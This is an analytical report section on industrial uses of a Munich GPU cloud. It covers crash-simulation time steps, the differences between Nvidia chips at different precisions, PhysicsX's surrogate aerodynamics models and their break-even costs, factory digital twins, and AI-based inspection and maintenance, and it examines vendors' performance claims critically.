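### Why a crash takes 100,000 steps

Engineers call the pieces of metal in a crash simulation elements. Most are flat patches of the car's body, and their corners, called nodes, carry the mass. In each time step the solver goes through the same sequence:

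1. It measures how far each element has stretched, bent or sheared.
2. It calculates the resulting force from a material law, which also determines when the metal deforms permanently or tears.
3. It checks which parts have come into contact and adds forces that stop them from passing through each other.
4. It divides the force at each node by the node's mass to get the acceleration, then updates the speed and position.

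This method is called explicit, because each new position follows directly from the last one without a large set of equations to solve. The drawback is that the steps have to be extremely short. A blow travels through steel as a wave at about 5,000 metres a second. If the wave could cross a whole element within one step, it would reach nodes that the solver had not yet included in the calculation, and the errors would grow until the simulation collapsed. The longest safe step is therefore:

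time step = element size ÷ wave speed = 0.005 m ÷ 5,000 m/s = 0.000001 s

With 5-millimetre elements, the time step is about one microsecond. A crash lasts about 100 milliseconds, so the solver needs about 100,000 steps. A model with 10 million elements therefore requires a trillion element updates.

Halving the element size to 2.5 millimetres doubles the number of steps and, for sheet metal, quadruples the number of elements, so the amount of computation rises eightfold. In a simple solver that uses one time step for the whole car, the smallest element determines the length of that step, and a single 1-millimetre element would raise the number of steps to 500,000. Engineers often avoid this by artificially adding mass to the smallest elements. Waves travel more slowly through denser material, so quadrupling an element's mass allows a step twice as long. The added mass has to stay small,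 or the simulated car will hit the wall harder than the real one.

A GPU can update many elements at once, but it must calculate the time steps in order because each one starts from the result of the last. If a step takes 0.2 seconds, simulating the crash takes about five and a half hours. Contact calculations are also harder to divide among GPUs than airflow calculations. The cells around a car usually keep the same neighbours, whereas a crumpling bonnet keeps touching new parts. The front of the car also needs far more computation than the undamaged rear, so some GPUs may sit idle while others finish.

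The BMW and Volvo speedups therefore don't apply to crash tests. A manufacturer would have to run one of its own crash models in Munich to find out what it would gain.

### Which solvers need 64-bit chips

The choice of chip matters more for the expansion than it did for the first stage. According to Bernhard, Deutsche Telekom will add Nvidia's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, to the existing B200 systems and double the number of high-performance chips. The Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly newspaper, also reports that the new chips are B300s. Nvidia designed the B300 mainly for AI and removed most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic.

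The table gives Nvidia's specifications per GPU. For the B200 and B300, the speeds are one-eighth of the figure for an eight-GPU board.

| | B200 | B300 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 37 | about 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 32-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 75 | 75 | 120 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 180 | up to 288 | 96 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |

The B300 is about 30 times slower than the older B200 at 64-bit precision, and even slower than the RTX PRO 6000. Deutsche Telekom hasn't announced how many B300s it will install. Adding 10,000 would raise the site's 64-bit speed by only about 5 percent, from 0.23 to a little over 0.24 exaFLOPS.

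A 64-bit airflow simulation would probably run slower on a B300 than on a B200, but by much less than the 30-fold difference in their specifications. In a common step of an airflow solver, the program reads an 8-byte number and a 4-byte label for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition. Memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second can supply enough data for about 1.3 teraFLOPS in this step. The B300 is just fast enough to keep up, and the B200 leaves most of its 37 teraFLOPS unused. Some slowdown is still likely because real programs don't reach peak speed and also contain steps with more arithmetic.

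The RTX PRO 6000 does 32-bit arithmetic faster than the B200, but its memory is five times slower. An airflow solver limited by memory speed would therefore run faster on the B200 at either precision.

Engineers can use 32-bit numbers for much of this work if the program handles rounding carefully. If a crash solver stores a part's position as 5 metres, the next larger 32-bit number is about half a micrometre away. Late in the crash, the part may be moving at 0.1 metres a second, or 0.1 micrometres per step. The computer would round each new position back to the old one, and the simulated part would stop moving. Programs avoid this by storing the running totals in 64 bits, or by storing only the distance moved, while they calculate the forces in 32 bits. Programmers call this combination mixed precision.

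Simcenter STAR-CCM+ comes in mixed-precision and 64-bit versions. Fluent offers both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, as does LS-DYNA, a widely used crash-simulation program from Ansys. Siemens, Ansys and Nvidia don't say in their announcements which precision the BMW and Volvo tests used, so a customer can't assume that a B300 would match those results.

| Simulation | Usual precision | Likely effect of a B300 instead of a B200 |
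|---|---|---|
| Car aerodynamics | Mixed, 32-bit or 64-bit | Little at 32-bit, some slowdown at 64-bit |
| Short crash tests | 32-bit or mixed, sometimes 64-bit | Little at 32-bit, larger slowdown at 64-bit |
| Stiffness and vibration of a body | 64-bit | Large slowdown |
| Combustion with detailed chemistry | 64-bit | Large slowdown |

Stiffness calculations lose the most performance. Unlike a crash test, they require the solver to find a position for every node at which all the forces balance, so it must solve millions of equations together. A thin metal sheet is hard to stretch but easy to bend, which puts very large and very small numbers in the same equations, and 32-bit rounding can erase the small ones. The solver also uses each number many times after loading it, so the arithmetic circuits limit its speed, not the memory. Nvidia's routines for imitating 64-bit multiplication with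 lower-precision circuits may recover some of the loss, but only in programs that support them.

A manufacturer that needs 64-bit solvers should therefore ask specifically for the B200. Because the first stage is sold out, new customers may be offered the B300 instead. It has more memory and the same 32-bit speed, so it is a good substitute for mixed-precision airflow work, but it is a poor one for stiffness calculations.

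### Daimler Truck and the testing of vehicle functions

The most specific time saving that T-Systems has reported from a named vehicle maker concerns tests of new vehicle functions, not simulations of airflow or crashes. Abolhassan said at a press conference in November 2026 that these tests now take Daimler Truck less than one day instead of seven, as Bernhard reports. Abolhassan apparently didn't specify the functions, the number of tests or the computers that Daimler Truck had used before.

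In the car industry, a "function" usually means something the vehicle's software does, such as emergency braking, lane keeping or battery management. Daimler Truck's vehicles increasingly depend on software, and the company uses digital twins of the vehicles and their components (AI Magazine, 2025). Abolhassan was therefore most likely referring to simulated software tests, though the company could also have been testing mechanical or electrical systems.

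A simulated test of emergency braking might begin with a truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour towards a stationary car. The simulator calculates what the truck's camera and radar would detect and passes this to the braking software. The software decides whether to brake, and a model of the truck calculates how the vehicle responds, given its load, its tyres and the road surface. The simulator then advances the scene by perhaps a hundredth of a second and repeats these steps. At the end it records whether the truck stopped in time.

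One such test proves little, so engineers vary the conditions. Ten speeds, ten distances, ten loads and ten kinds of weather and road surface make 10,000 combinations. Load matters especially for trucks, which may weigh 15 tonnes empty and 40 tonnes full. Engineers usually repeat the whole set after a software change, in case a correction for one situation has caused a fault in another.

These tests don't depend on each other, so they can all run at the same time. If each of the 10,000 tests takes one minute, a single computer needs 10,000 minutes, or about seven days. Eight identical computers would finish in about 21 hours.

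| Computers running at once | Time for 10,000 one-minute tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 days |
| 8 | 20.8 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Running the tests in parallel could therefore account for all of Daimler Truck's gain, without a faster chip or any AI. Renting a cloud would still make sense, because a company that tests new software once a month has no use for 100 computers on the other days. But the saving would not be specific to Munich, since any cloud with enough computers could provide it.

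GPUs would help with some of these tests more than others. Simulated camera images need the ray-tracing circuits of the RTX PRO 6000, and software that recognises pedestrians usually contains a neural network, which runs well on any of the site's GPUs. A test of the battery management software needs neither ray tracing nor a neural network and would run well on ordinary processors. Tests that wire the truck's actual control unit to a simulator have to run in real time, because the unit can't work any faster than it does on the road, so the only way to speed them up is to build more test rigs.

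A shorter simulation also doesn't shorten the road tests that follow. Autohaus' *Entwicklung autonomer Autos* ("Development of autonomous cars", June 2026) describes how developers now use millions of virtual test kilometres and AI-generated hazards, but leaves open whether these may replace real test drives. Lamm (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, considers simulation essential for large-scale testing of automated driving, and argues that developers have to model and communicate the uncertainty in their data. For example, a simulated radar that never misses a wet pedestrian would make the braking software look safer than it is, and running the test 10,000 times would not reveal the mistake. Engineers still have to compare a sample of the simulated tests with real ones on a test track.

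## AI models that predict simulation results

A surrogate model is a neural network trained on the results of many solver runs. It can estimate the pressures on a new car, or the stresses in a new bracket, in well under a second. A solver normally starts every simulation from scratch, so if an engineer raises a car's roof by a centimetre, it calculates the whole airflow again, even though the result will closely resemble the last one. The main supplier of surrogates on the Industrial AI Cloud is PhysicsX, a London company.

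### Building a surrogate

*Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) describes how PhysicsX produced example simulations, starting with 260 digital cars, from small hatchbacks to off-road trucks. Its engineers chose changes to the parts that affect airflow most, such as the roofline and the front end, and combined them into about 100 variants of each car using Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 variants, this method divides the range of each change, such as roof height, into 100 equal slices and uses each slice once, so the values cover the whole range evenly. Siemens' STAR-CCM+ then calculated the steady airflow around each variant at 30 metres a second. By March 2026 PhysicsX had 20,486 simulations.

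The engineers then have to turn each shape into numbers. If all the designs are versions of one part, such as an air duct, a short list of measurements like width and curvature is enough. A surrogate built this way can't handle a part that needs a different set of measurements. The more general method describes the surface as a cloud of points, each with its position and the direction the surface faces there.

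The engineers then train the network to match the solver's pressures at every point. A common training loss, the measure of error that the program reduces, is the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ (p̂ᵢⱼ(θ) − pᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of designs, M the number of points on each, pᵢⱼ the solver's pressure at point j of design i, and p̂ᵢⱼ(θ) the network's prediction with parameters θ. For a strength calculation, stresses replace pressures. Squaring makes one error of 10 count as much as a hundred errors of 1, so the training concentrates on the largest errors.

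The engineers keep some designs out of the training and use them as a test. The usual score is the relative L2 error:

error = √Σⱼ(p̂ⱼ − pⱼ)² ÷ √Σⱼpⱼ²

Suppose the solver finds pressures of 300, −400 and 0 pascals at three points, and the network is wrong by 30, 40 and 0. The relative error is 50 ÷ 500, or 10 percent. The drag error may be smaller, because an overestimate in one place can cancel an underestimate in another.

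Finally, the engineers use the surrogate to search for better designs. PhysicsX's *AI-Driven Brake Cooling Optimization* (2025) gives an example from an unnamed carmaker. The aim was to blow more cooling air onto a brake disc without increasing the flow through the duct, which would have added drag. Ten measurements described the duct and the air guide. The surrogate identified promising shapes, a solver calculated the flow for each, and the results were added to the training data. The search took 50 solver runs for the first vehicle and 25 for a second, where it reused what the network had already learned. PhysicsX estimates that a surrogate with a fixed training set might have needed more than 200. It reports a double-digit percentage increase in cooling air.

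### Types of network

Air that hits a wing mirror changes the pressure on the side window behind it, so a network has to relate points some distance apart. The main types of network differ in how they do this. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven networks on DrivAerNet++, a public collection of more than 8,000 car simulations. The table shows one network of each type, with its error in surface pressure on 1,154 test cars and its time per prediction on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU.

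| Type | Example | How it relates points | Pressure error | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point network | PointNet | Handles each point separately, then adds one summary of the whole shape | 38% | 1.5 |
| Neural operator | Fourier Neural Operator | Describes the pressures as a sum of waves on a regular grid | 30% | 2.1 |
| Graph network | RegDGCNN | Passes information between neighbouring points | 20% | 232 |
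| Triplane network | TripNet | Projects the 3D shape onto three flat planes | 16% | 15 |
| Transformer | AB-UPT | Calculates how strongly each part of the car affects every other part | 14% | 31 |

A graph network needs many rounds of message passing before information from the bonnet reaches the boot. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can connect the two in one step, but it has to compare every pair of points, and 100,000 points form about 10 billion pairs. AB-UPT therefore compares only a smaller set of selected points with each other and uses them to calculate the results for the rest.

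Even the best network had a pressure error of 14 percent, and Elrefaie and colleagues did not test drag. All the cars in DrivAerNet++ are variants of three base shapes, and the standard split puts variants of all three into both the training set and the test set. This made the test easier than it looks, because the network was trained on cars that closely resemble every car in the test.

### PhysicsX and its agreement with T-Systems

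Jacomo Corbo and Robin Tuluie, former colleagues in Formula 1, founded PhysicsX, which officially launched in 2020 (Subhani, *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation*, 2026). PhysicsX (2026) says it has more than 300 employees and raised $300 million in June 2026 at a valuation of about $2.4 billion. Nvidia and Siemens are among its investors, so two of the Munich cloud's main suppliers have a financial interest in the company's success.

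PhysicsX's agreement with Deutsche Telekom runs for three years from November 2025. According to PhysicsX (2025), the company trains its own models on the Industrial AI Cloud and offers its software to customers there. T-Systems helps manufacturers start using the cloud and the software, and the two companies send joint teams of engineers to customers. PhysicsX's software went live in Munich the day the cloud opened, according to its *From Compute to Capability* (2026).

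The software has three main parts, according to PhysicsX's *Engineering in the Age of Physics AI* (2026). Simulation Workbench starts solver runs, collects their results and converts them into training data. AI Workbench trains the networks. Engineering Applications gives designers a web page where they can change a shape and see the predicted effect without knowing anything about neural networks. Manufacturers can keep their existing solvers, including STAR-CCM+. In *The AI-Native Engineering Platform*, PhysicsX also promises that each customer's data will train only that customer's models, which matters to a carmaker whose next car is still secret.

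Subhani lists the aircraft maker Leonardo, Audi and the mining company Rio Tinto among PhysicsX's partners. PhysicsX doesn't give a measured result for any of them in its accounts of the software and the Munich partnership. The brake project has figures but no named customer, and it ran on Amazon's cloud. PhysicsX also sells its software on Microsoft's cloud. In March, PhysicsX (2026) announced that it was also selling the software on the cloud of the American provider CoreWeave. A company can therefore use PhysicsX's software without using the Industrial AI Cloud.

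### Tests on unfamiliar cars

A carmaker usually wants predictions for a new model rather than for another variant of a car in someone else's dataset. PhysicsX tested such predictions by keeping some base cars and all their variants out of the training data. It trained the same type of transformer separately on each of three datasets: DrivAerNet++, Luminary's public SHIFT-SUV collection, and its own PXNetCar. It measured the pressure error and how well each network ranked the cars by drag, on a scale where 100 percent means the correct order and zero means no relation to it.

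| Dataset | Base cars | Pressure error, familiar cars | Pressure error, unfamiliar cars | Drag ranking, familiar cars | Drag ranking, unfamiliar cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | 2 | 5.2% | 9.6% | 97.3% | 83.5% |
| DrivAerNet++ | 3 | 13.5% | 19.9% | 93.5% | 69.1% |
| PXNetCar | 260 | 15.1% | 39.1% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

The error rose most on PXNetCar, the most varied dataset, but its 12 unfamiliar test cars also differed much more from the training cars than those in the other two tests did. The larger rise therefore doesn't mean variety is harmful. The greater difference between test and training cars also makes the PXNetCar test the most realistic of the three.

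On these 12 cars, the predicted drag coefficient was wrong by 0.032 on average. Aerodynamics engineers pursue improvements of about 0.01, so they could not rely on the network to judge whether a small change to an unfamiliar car was worth making. Training on all three datasets together lowered the error to 0.025.

Adding training designs reduces the drag error slowly. PhysicsX found that the error is proportional to the number of designs raised to the power −0.183, so doubling the data removes about 12 percent of it. PhysicsX considers an error of about 0.005 useful and hopes to reach it with around 100,000 designs. At the measured rate, however, going from 18,804 designs to 100,000 would lower the error only from 0.032 to about 0.024. The company acknowledges that it has to improve the rate as well as add data.

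A change of solver can reduce accuracy more than a change of car. The network trained on SHIFT-SUV scored 83.5 percent for ranking unfamiliar cars from its own dataset but only 8.4 percent for those from DrivAerNet++, which is close to random. The two datasets differ in both cars and solver settings, so the test can't fully separate the two effects. Training on all three datasets raised the DrivAerNet++ score to 73.7 percent. PhysicsX had not yet tested a solver that was missing from the training data, a situation many new customers face.

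In August it addressed this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a customer's own simulations. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* (2026) introduces PX-Car-Aero-v1, a transformer trained on 33,203 simulations of variants of 444 cars. The model doesn't need a mesh of the air around the car, so it skips a step that took an hour in Volvo's simulations.

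PhysicsX fine-tuned the model on a production SUV, using a more detailed type of simulation that the original training did not include. PhysicsX then tested how often the model picked the lower-drag variant from a pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Simulations of the SUV | Fine-tuned model | Same network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76.8% | 51.9% |
| 25 | 85.6% | 68.3% |

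Fine-tuning needed about 80 percent fewer simulations to reach the same accuracy. On DrivAerML, a dataset from outside the company, the reduction was 30 to 70 percent, and 25 simulations were enough to pick the better variant about 95 percent of the time. These results make surrogates much more practical for a carmaker that is refining one vehicle. But the test variants belonged to the same car as the fine-tuning data, so the problem with unfamiliar cars remains, and the carmaker would have to run some new simulations for its next vehicle.

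PhysicsX made a bolder claim for aircraft. It launched its LGM-Aero model in December 2024 after training it on more than 25 million shapes and tens of thousands of simulations, according to Digital Engineering 24/7. Corbo said the technology could produce results in seconds that were as accurate as numerical simulation, and PhysicsX said the model could handle new flying shapes without further training. Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization* instead describes customers tuning the model with their own simulations before using it. The later car tests suggest that tuning first is safer, although they don't measure how LGM-Aero performs on aircraft.

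### Catching a wrong prediction

A solver applies conservation of mass and momentum to any shape, whereas an ordinary surrogate relies only on patterns in its training data. If air followed the rear window smoothly on all the training cars, the network may also predict smooth flow over a steeper window, where the real flow would break away. The predicted pressures would look plausible, but the predicted drag would be far too low.

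As a safeguard, PhysicsX estimates the uncertainty of each prediction with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times while switching off random parts of the network. If the answers differ widely, the engineer should not trust them. The method is imperfect because every version of the network learned from the same cars, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

The usual reply is that the engineer will run the solver on the final design anyway and later test a real part. These checks catch bad designs that the surrogate rated as good. Such mistakes are common in a search because it tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. If 1,000 designs all have a true drag coefficient of 0.250, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.005, the apparent winner will have a predicted coefficient of about 0.234. One solver run would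 show that it is no better than the rest.

But the final check can't recover a good design that the surrogate wrongly rejected, because nobody simulates it. Engineers can reduce this loss by also simulating some designs with uncertain predictions and adding the results to the training data, as PhysicsX did with the brake duct. The final check also can't detect the solver's own errors. If the solver underestimates the eddies behind a car, the surrogate will learn the same mistake, and engineers would need a wind tunnel or road test to find it.

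### When a surrogate pays for itself

Because a surrogate needs solver runs before it can replace any, it saves computing time only if the engineers have enough further designs to evaluate. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a customer. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 500 designs at 16 GPU-hours each, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour, and then spends 2,000 GPU-hours on training:

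500 × 16 + 2,000 = 10,000 GPU-hours

If a prediction costs almost nothing, each further design saves 16 GPU-hours. The manufacturer recovers the cost after 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 designs. The same calculation in general form is:

designs to break even = training runs + (GPU-hours for training ÷ GPU-hours per solver run)

The number of further designs must therefore exceed the number of training runs, however slow the solver is. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

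| Illustrative case | Cost before the first prediction (GPU-hours) | Further designs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new solver runs, training from scratch | 10,000 | 625 |
| The same, but the solver checks one prediction in ten | 10,000 | 695 |
| The manufacturer already has the 500 results | 2,000 | 125 |
| Fine-tuning with 100 runs and 200 GPU-hours of training | 1,800 | 113 |
| A faster solver that needs one GPU-hour per design | 2,500 | 2,500 |

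The fourth case uses PhysicsX's 80 percent saving on simulations and assumes a similar reduction in training time, but leaves out the price of the ready-made model. The last case shows that faster solvers, the other main product of a GPU cloud, weaken the argument for surrogates. PhysicsX's *The Real Promise of Physics AI Isn't Faster Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that the business case is much less obvious where a simulation takes minutes. The company also lists costs that the table omits, such as preparing the data and updating the model when designs change.

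Surrogates also save time. Volvo's engineers could run three or four simulations a day on eight GPUs, so 625 designs would take about six months. A surrogate could evaluate them in under a minute, which lets a designer try ideas during a meeting. But a search may evaluate thousands of shapes that no engineer would have simulated. The manufacturer can't count those evaluations as savings, and they are useful only if they lead to a better product.

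Surrogates initially increase the solver work on the Munich cloud. Solver runs use 8,000 of the 10,000 GPU-hours in the first case, and PhysicsX says that producing simulations is usually the largest cost. The surrogate networks are small. The one in PhysicsX's March tests has about 28 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than Soofi, so they would fit easily on any GPU at the site.

### T-Systems' claims of 100 times faster and 70 percent fewer prototypes

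T-Systems promises the aerospace industry simulations up to 100 times faster, most likely by using surrogates. Anderl makes a similar claim, writing that "AI-supported, physics-based simulations" let engineers work through variants "hundreds of times faster". Neither Anderl's article nor the slides by Anderl and colleagues give a baseline or mention the cost of training data.

Whether T-Systems counts that cost makes an enormous difference. A prediction that takes 31 milliseconds, like those of AB-UPT, is almost two million times faster than 16 hours on one GPU. A factor of 100 is easy to reach if the comparison begins after training. With the 10,000 GPU-hours included, the illustrative manufacturer would need far more designs:

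| Further designs | Computing saved, with training counted |
|---|---|
| 625 | None |
| 6,250 | 10 times less than with the solver |
| 62,500 | 100 times less than with the solver |

Few engineering teams would simulate 62,500 versions of a product. If the solver also checked one in every hundred predictions, the overall gain would stay below 100-fold, however many designs the team evaluated. The claim is therefore believable for the time an engineer waits for an answer, but not for the total computing a typical project requires.

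T-Systems uses the 70 percent figure inconsistently, promising up to 70 percent fewer prototypes in the slides but up to 70 percent less development effort for prototypes in Anderl's article. At the full 70 percent, a manufacturer that builds ten prototypes would build only three under the first promise, but might still build all ten under the second, with less work on each.

A surrogate directly replaces solver runs, not prototypes, and manufacturers already use solvers to avoid building prototypes. Surrogates could reduce the number of prototypes further by finding weak designs earlier, but the manufacturer would still need real parts to check the simulations, test durability and obtain safety approval. To support the claim, T-Systems would have to show how many prototypes a manufacturer built for two comparable products, one developed with ordinary simulation and the other with surrogates.

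## Digital models of factories and AI in production

A carmaker can build a prototype of a car but not of a whole factory, so planners often discover mistakes in a factory plan only during installation, when a robot arm hits a pillar or a conveyor can't keep up with the machines. They use a digital twin of the factory to find such mistakes while they are still cheap to correct.

### How planners build a factory twin

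A digital model of a factory starts with the building plans, which show the walls, pillars, pipes and doors. Old factories rarely match their drawings, so a surveyor often scans the halls with a laser, which records the positions of millions of points. Machine makers supply 3D models that include how each joint moves and how long each operation takes. The product's design shows how much space the product needs as it moves through the hall. In a running factory, sensors and machine controllers add live data, such as which machines have stopped and how many parts are waiting. For a factory that doesn't exist yet, planners have to estimate these values.

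The files come from different programs and have to fit into one scene. If a program reads a robot model's millimetres as metres, the robot appears a thousand times too large. The OpenUSD format helps by stacking the data in layers, for example one for the building, one for the machines and one for a proposed change. If two layers give different positions for the same press, the program uses the one from the higher layer. A planner can therefore move the press in a separate layer without changing the original file, and undo the move by deleting that layer.

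A digital twin stays accurate only if it is updated when the factory changes. If a maintenance team reroutes a pipe and nobody updates the model, a new machine that fits in the twin may not fit in the factory hall.

### Testing a plan before building it

Planners use discrete-event simulation to test the flow of materials. The program keeps a list of upcoming events, such as a machine finishing a part or a vehicle arriving with a pallet. It jumps to the earliest event, updates the state of the factory and adds any resulting events to the list. It skips the time between events, so it can simulate a week of production quickly.

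Suppose a line has three stations that take 55, 60 and 50 seconds per part. The slowest station limits the line to 60 parts an hour. Suppose also that each station works only 95 percent of the time because of breakdowns. If there is no room to store parts between stations, every breakdown stops the whole line:

60 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 51.4 parts an hour

With plenty of storage, the other stations can carry on, and only breakdowns at the slowest one matter:

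60 × 0.95 = 57 parts an hour

Storage takes up floor space, so the planner wants the smallest amount that recovers most of the difference. That amount is hard to work out by hand because breakdowns vary in length and can overlap. The simulation can test each storage size over many simulated weeks.

A factory model with 10,000 objects contains almost 50 million pairs that could collide. To check them, the program first puts a simple box around each object and discards the pairs whose boxes don't overlap, then compares the exact 3D surfaces of the rest. Moving objects also need checks at short intervals. A robot arm that moves at 2 metres a second travels 2 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, so checks that far apart could miss a collision with a thin metal sheet.

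To assess a layout, planners can add up the distance materials travel. If a station receives 60 deliveries an hour, moving it 50 metres closer to the warehouse saves 6 kilometres of driving an hour, counting the return trips. A transport vehicle with an average speed of 1.5 metres a second covers 5.4 kilometres an hour, so the factory would need about one fewer vehicle.

These tests differ in how much they need GPUs. A material-flow simulation handles events one after another, which suits a CPU, and planners can run many versions in parallel on CPUs too. A manufacturer that only wants to know how much storage to put between its machines therefore has little reason to rent a GPU in Munich. GPUs matter for realistic 3D images, simulated cameras and detailed physics.

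### What Omniverse and Digital Twin Composer each do

Omniverse supplies the shared 3D scene, the realistic images, and the simulation of physics and sensors. A company using only Omniverse would have to write its own connections to its design files and machine controllers.

Siemens' Digital Twin Composer provides such connections, so a planner can click on a machine in the scene and see its actual performance. Siemens already sells many of the design programs and controllers that produce the data, which gives it an advantage in connecting them. A manufacturer with equipment from many other suppliers would have more work connecting it.

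### BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Schaeffler

All three companies were already building factory models when Nvidia announced the German cloud in June 2025. Schaeffler, a German bearing and vehicle-parts maker with more than 100 plants, is building its models with Siemens applications that use Omniverse. The table combines Nvidia's descriptions with those in RoboticsTomorrow's *From Simulation to Scale* (2025).

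| Company | Use of the factory models | Reported benefit | Where the computing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Planning whole plants; developing robots and image recognition before installation | Planners around the world can work on one model at once | Not given |
| Mercedes-Benz | Designing and improving assembly lines | Less downtime, no figure | Not given |
| Schaeffler | Planning plants; testing robots' tasks | Faster installation and lower engineering costs, no figures | Works with Microsoft's Azure cloud; exact division not given |

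Schaeffler's project is the clearest example of a model leading to a change on the factory floor. Its engineers simulate a robot's task in Omniverse with software from Wandelbots, a German robotics company, and reduce the time it takes. According to RoboticsTomorrow, the real robot can then carry out the task without reprogramming. Nvidia wrote that the first uses were "progressing toward series maturity", so they were not yet routine in June 2025.

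Neither account contains a measured result from a plant, although Nvidia's announcement gives a figure for BMW's airflow simulations. An engineer can run the same airflow simulation on two computers and compare them. The benefit of a digital twin in factory planning is harder to measure because a company builds each factory only once and can't see how the project would have gone without the twin. The company could still count the collisions that planners found in the model, or compare the time from installation to full production with that of an earlier plant.

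The Munich cloud opened eight months after this announcement, so the three companies must have started their models on other computers. They may have moved some of the work there since, but Nvidia's description of the projects is not evidence that they did.

Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom launches sovereign AI factory with 10000 Blackwell GPUs* reported that Siemens was deploying its digital-twin software in Munich, but Abolhassan wrote at the opening that Digital Twin Composer was still to come. In November 2026 the Bayerische Staatszeitung listed the simulation of complex production processes among the site's uses, without naming a factory. EDAG, whose planning platform is to use the Munich GPUs, also offers packages of simulation, AI and cloud services with T-Systems. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereignty for the SMEs* presents these packages as an affordable way for mid-sized manufacturers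 to start and includes production planning among their uses.

### Quality inspection

Quality assurance and predictive maintenance, two of the uses T-Systems lists for the cloud, both rely on a trained model to turn sensor data into a decision.

For a visual inspection, a camera photographs each part under fixed lighting. A neural network estimates the probability that the part has a defect, and a program decides whether to remove it from the line. The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost:

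remove the part if probability of a defect > cost of a needless check ÷ (cost of a needless check + cost of a missed defect)

If a needless check costs €2 and a missed defect costs €198, the program should remove every part with more than a 1 percent chance of a defect.

Even an accurate inspection system produces many false alarms because most parts are good. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 50 are defective. A system that catches 98 percent of the defects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good parts would remove 49 defective parts and about 100 good ones. About two thirds of the removed parts would be good, so someone would have to check them all again.

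Training is also difficult because defects are rare, and a new production line may have only a handful of examples. Engineers can train a network on good parts alone and have it flag anything unusual, or generate artificial pictures of scratches and dents. A factory twin can supply pictures with the right camera position and lighting before the line exists, which is one way to develop image recognition in advance, as BMW does.

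### Predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when data suggests that it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed date or after a breakdown. Bearings are a common example. When the outer ring of a ball bearing cracks, each ball knocks against the crack as it rolls past. Engineers can calculate how often this happens if the outer ring stands still and the balls press straight against it:

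knocks per second = (number of balls ÷ 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter ÷ pitch diameter)

The pitch diameter is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. A bearing with nine balls and a ball-to-pitch diameter ratio of 0.2, turning 25 times a second, produces 90 knocks a second if its outer ring is damaged. A sensor records the vibration, and a program separates it into its frequencies. A growing signal at 90 a second points to this damage.

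A trained model then combines this signal with the temperature, the load and the records of earlier failures to estimate the chance of a breakdown before the next planned stop. If a breakdown costs €50,000 and an early replacement costs €2,000, the factory should replace the bearing once that chance exceeds 4 percent. The main difficulty is again a lack of examples, because a well-maintained factory has few breakdowns. A machine maker that can collect data from hundreds of customers has more examples to train on than any one of them.

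### What has to run at the plant

If a factory makes one part every two seconds, an answer from Munich would usually arrive in time, even at a long distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 6 milliseconds to get from Hamburg to Munich and back. Routers and detours add to this. Sending a 5-megabyte image over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes another 40 milliseconds.

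Reliability is the stronger reason to keep inspection at the plant. A connection that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. In that time, a factory that makes one car a minute around the clock would have to stop production or let more than 500 cars through unchecked. The table gives typical requirements, which vary by factory.

| Task | Acceptable delay | Suitable place |
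|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, control of a robot's motors | A few milliseconds or less | In the machine |
| Inspection on a moving line | Tens of milliseconds to a few seconds | Computer at the plant |
| Walking through a 3D factory model | About a tenth of a second | Data centre, which sends video to the planner |
| Warning about a worn bearing | Hours or days | Plant or data centre |
| Layout simulation, training of models | Hours or days | Data centre |

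If 500 vibration sensors each take 20,000 two-byte readings a second, they produce 1.7 terabytes of data a day. A small computer at the plant can reduce the amount sent to the data centre by working out the vibration frequencies and sending only those.

It therefore makes sense to train an inspection network in Munich and run it at the factory. The plant sends new pictures, especially of parts that the network misjudged, and receives an improved network. This creates only modest demand for a large GPU cloud, because an inspection network may have a few tens of millions of parameters and one GPU can often train it within hours.

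T-Systems advertises AI "from edge to cloud", where "edge" means computers at or near the plant, but doesn't explain on its product page how it divides the work between the two. In a separate partnership for factory software, T-Systems leads the sales and installation of German Edge Cloud's ONCITE product, according to Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and German Edge Cloud join forces*.

### The paint-shop figures

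In their Hamburg slides, Anderl and colleagues use industrial painting as an example of quality control. They promise up to 30 percent more efficient planning, up to 65 percent lower operating costs and up to 50 percent time saved. They name neither a customer nor a baseline, and because each figure is a maximum, it is unclear whether one paint shop achieved all three.

The 65 percent figure is hard to believe for an entire paint shop, whose operating costs include paint, staff, maintenance, and energy for the ovens and ventilation. Even if AI halved every one of these, the total would fall by only 50 percent, and paint costs would be hard to halve because each car still needs a coat. The figure is more plausible for the cost of inspection alone. For example, going from six inspectors per shift to two would cut inspection staff by 67 percent. The slide's heading, "Quality control", fits this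 narrower reading, though Anderl and colleagues don't define the costs they counted.

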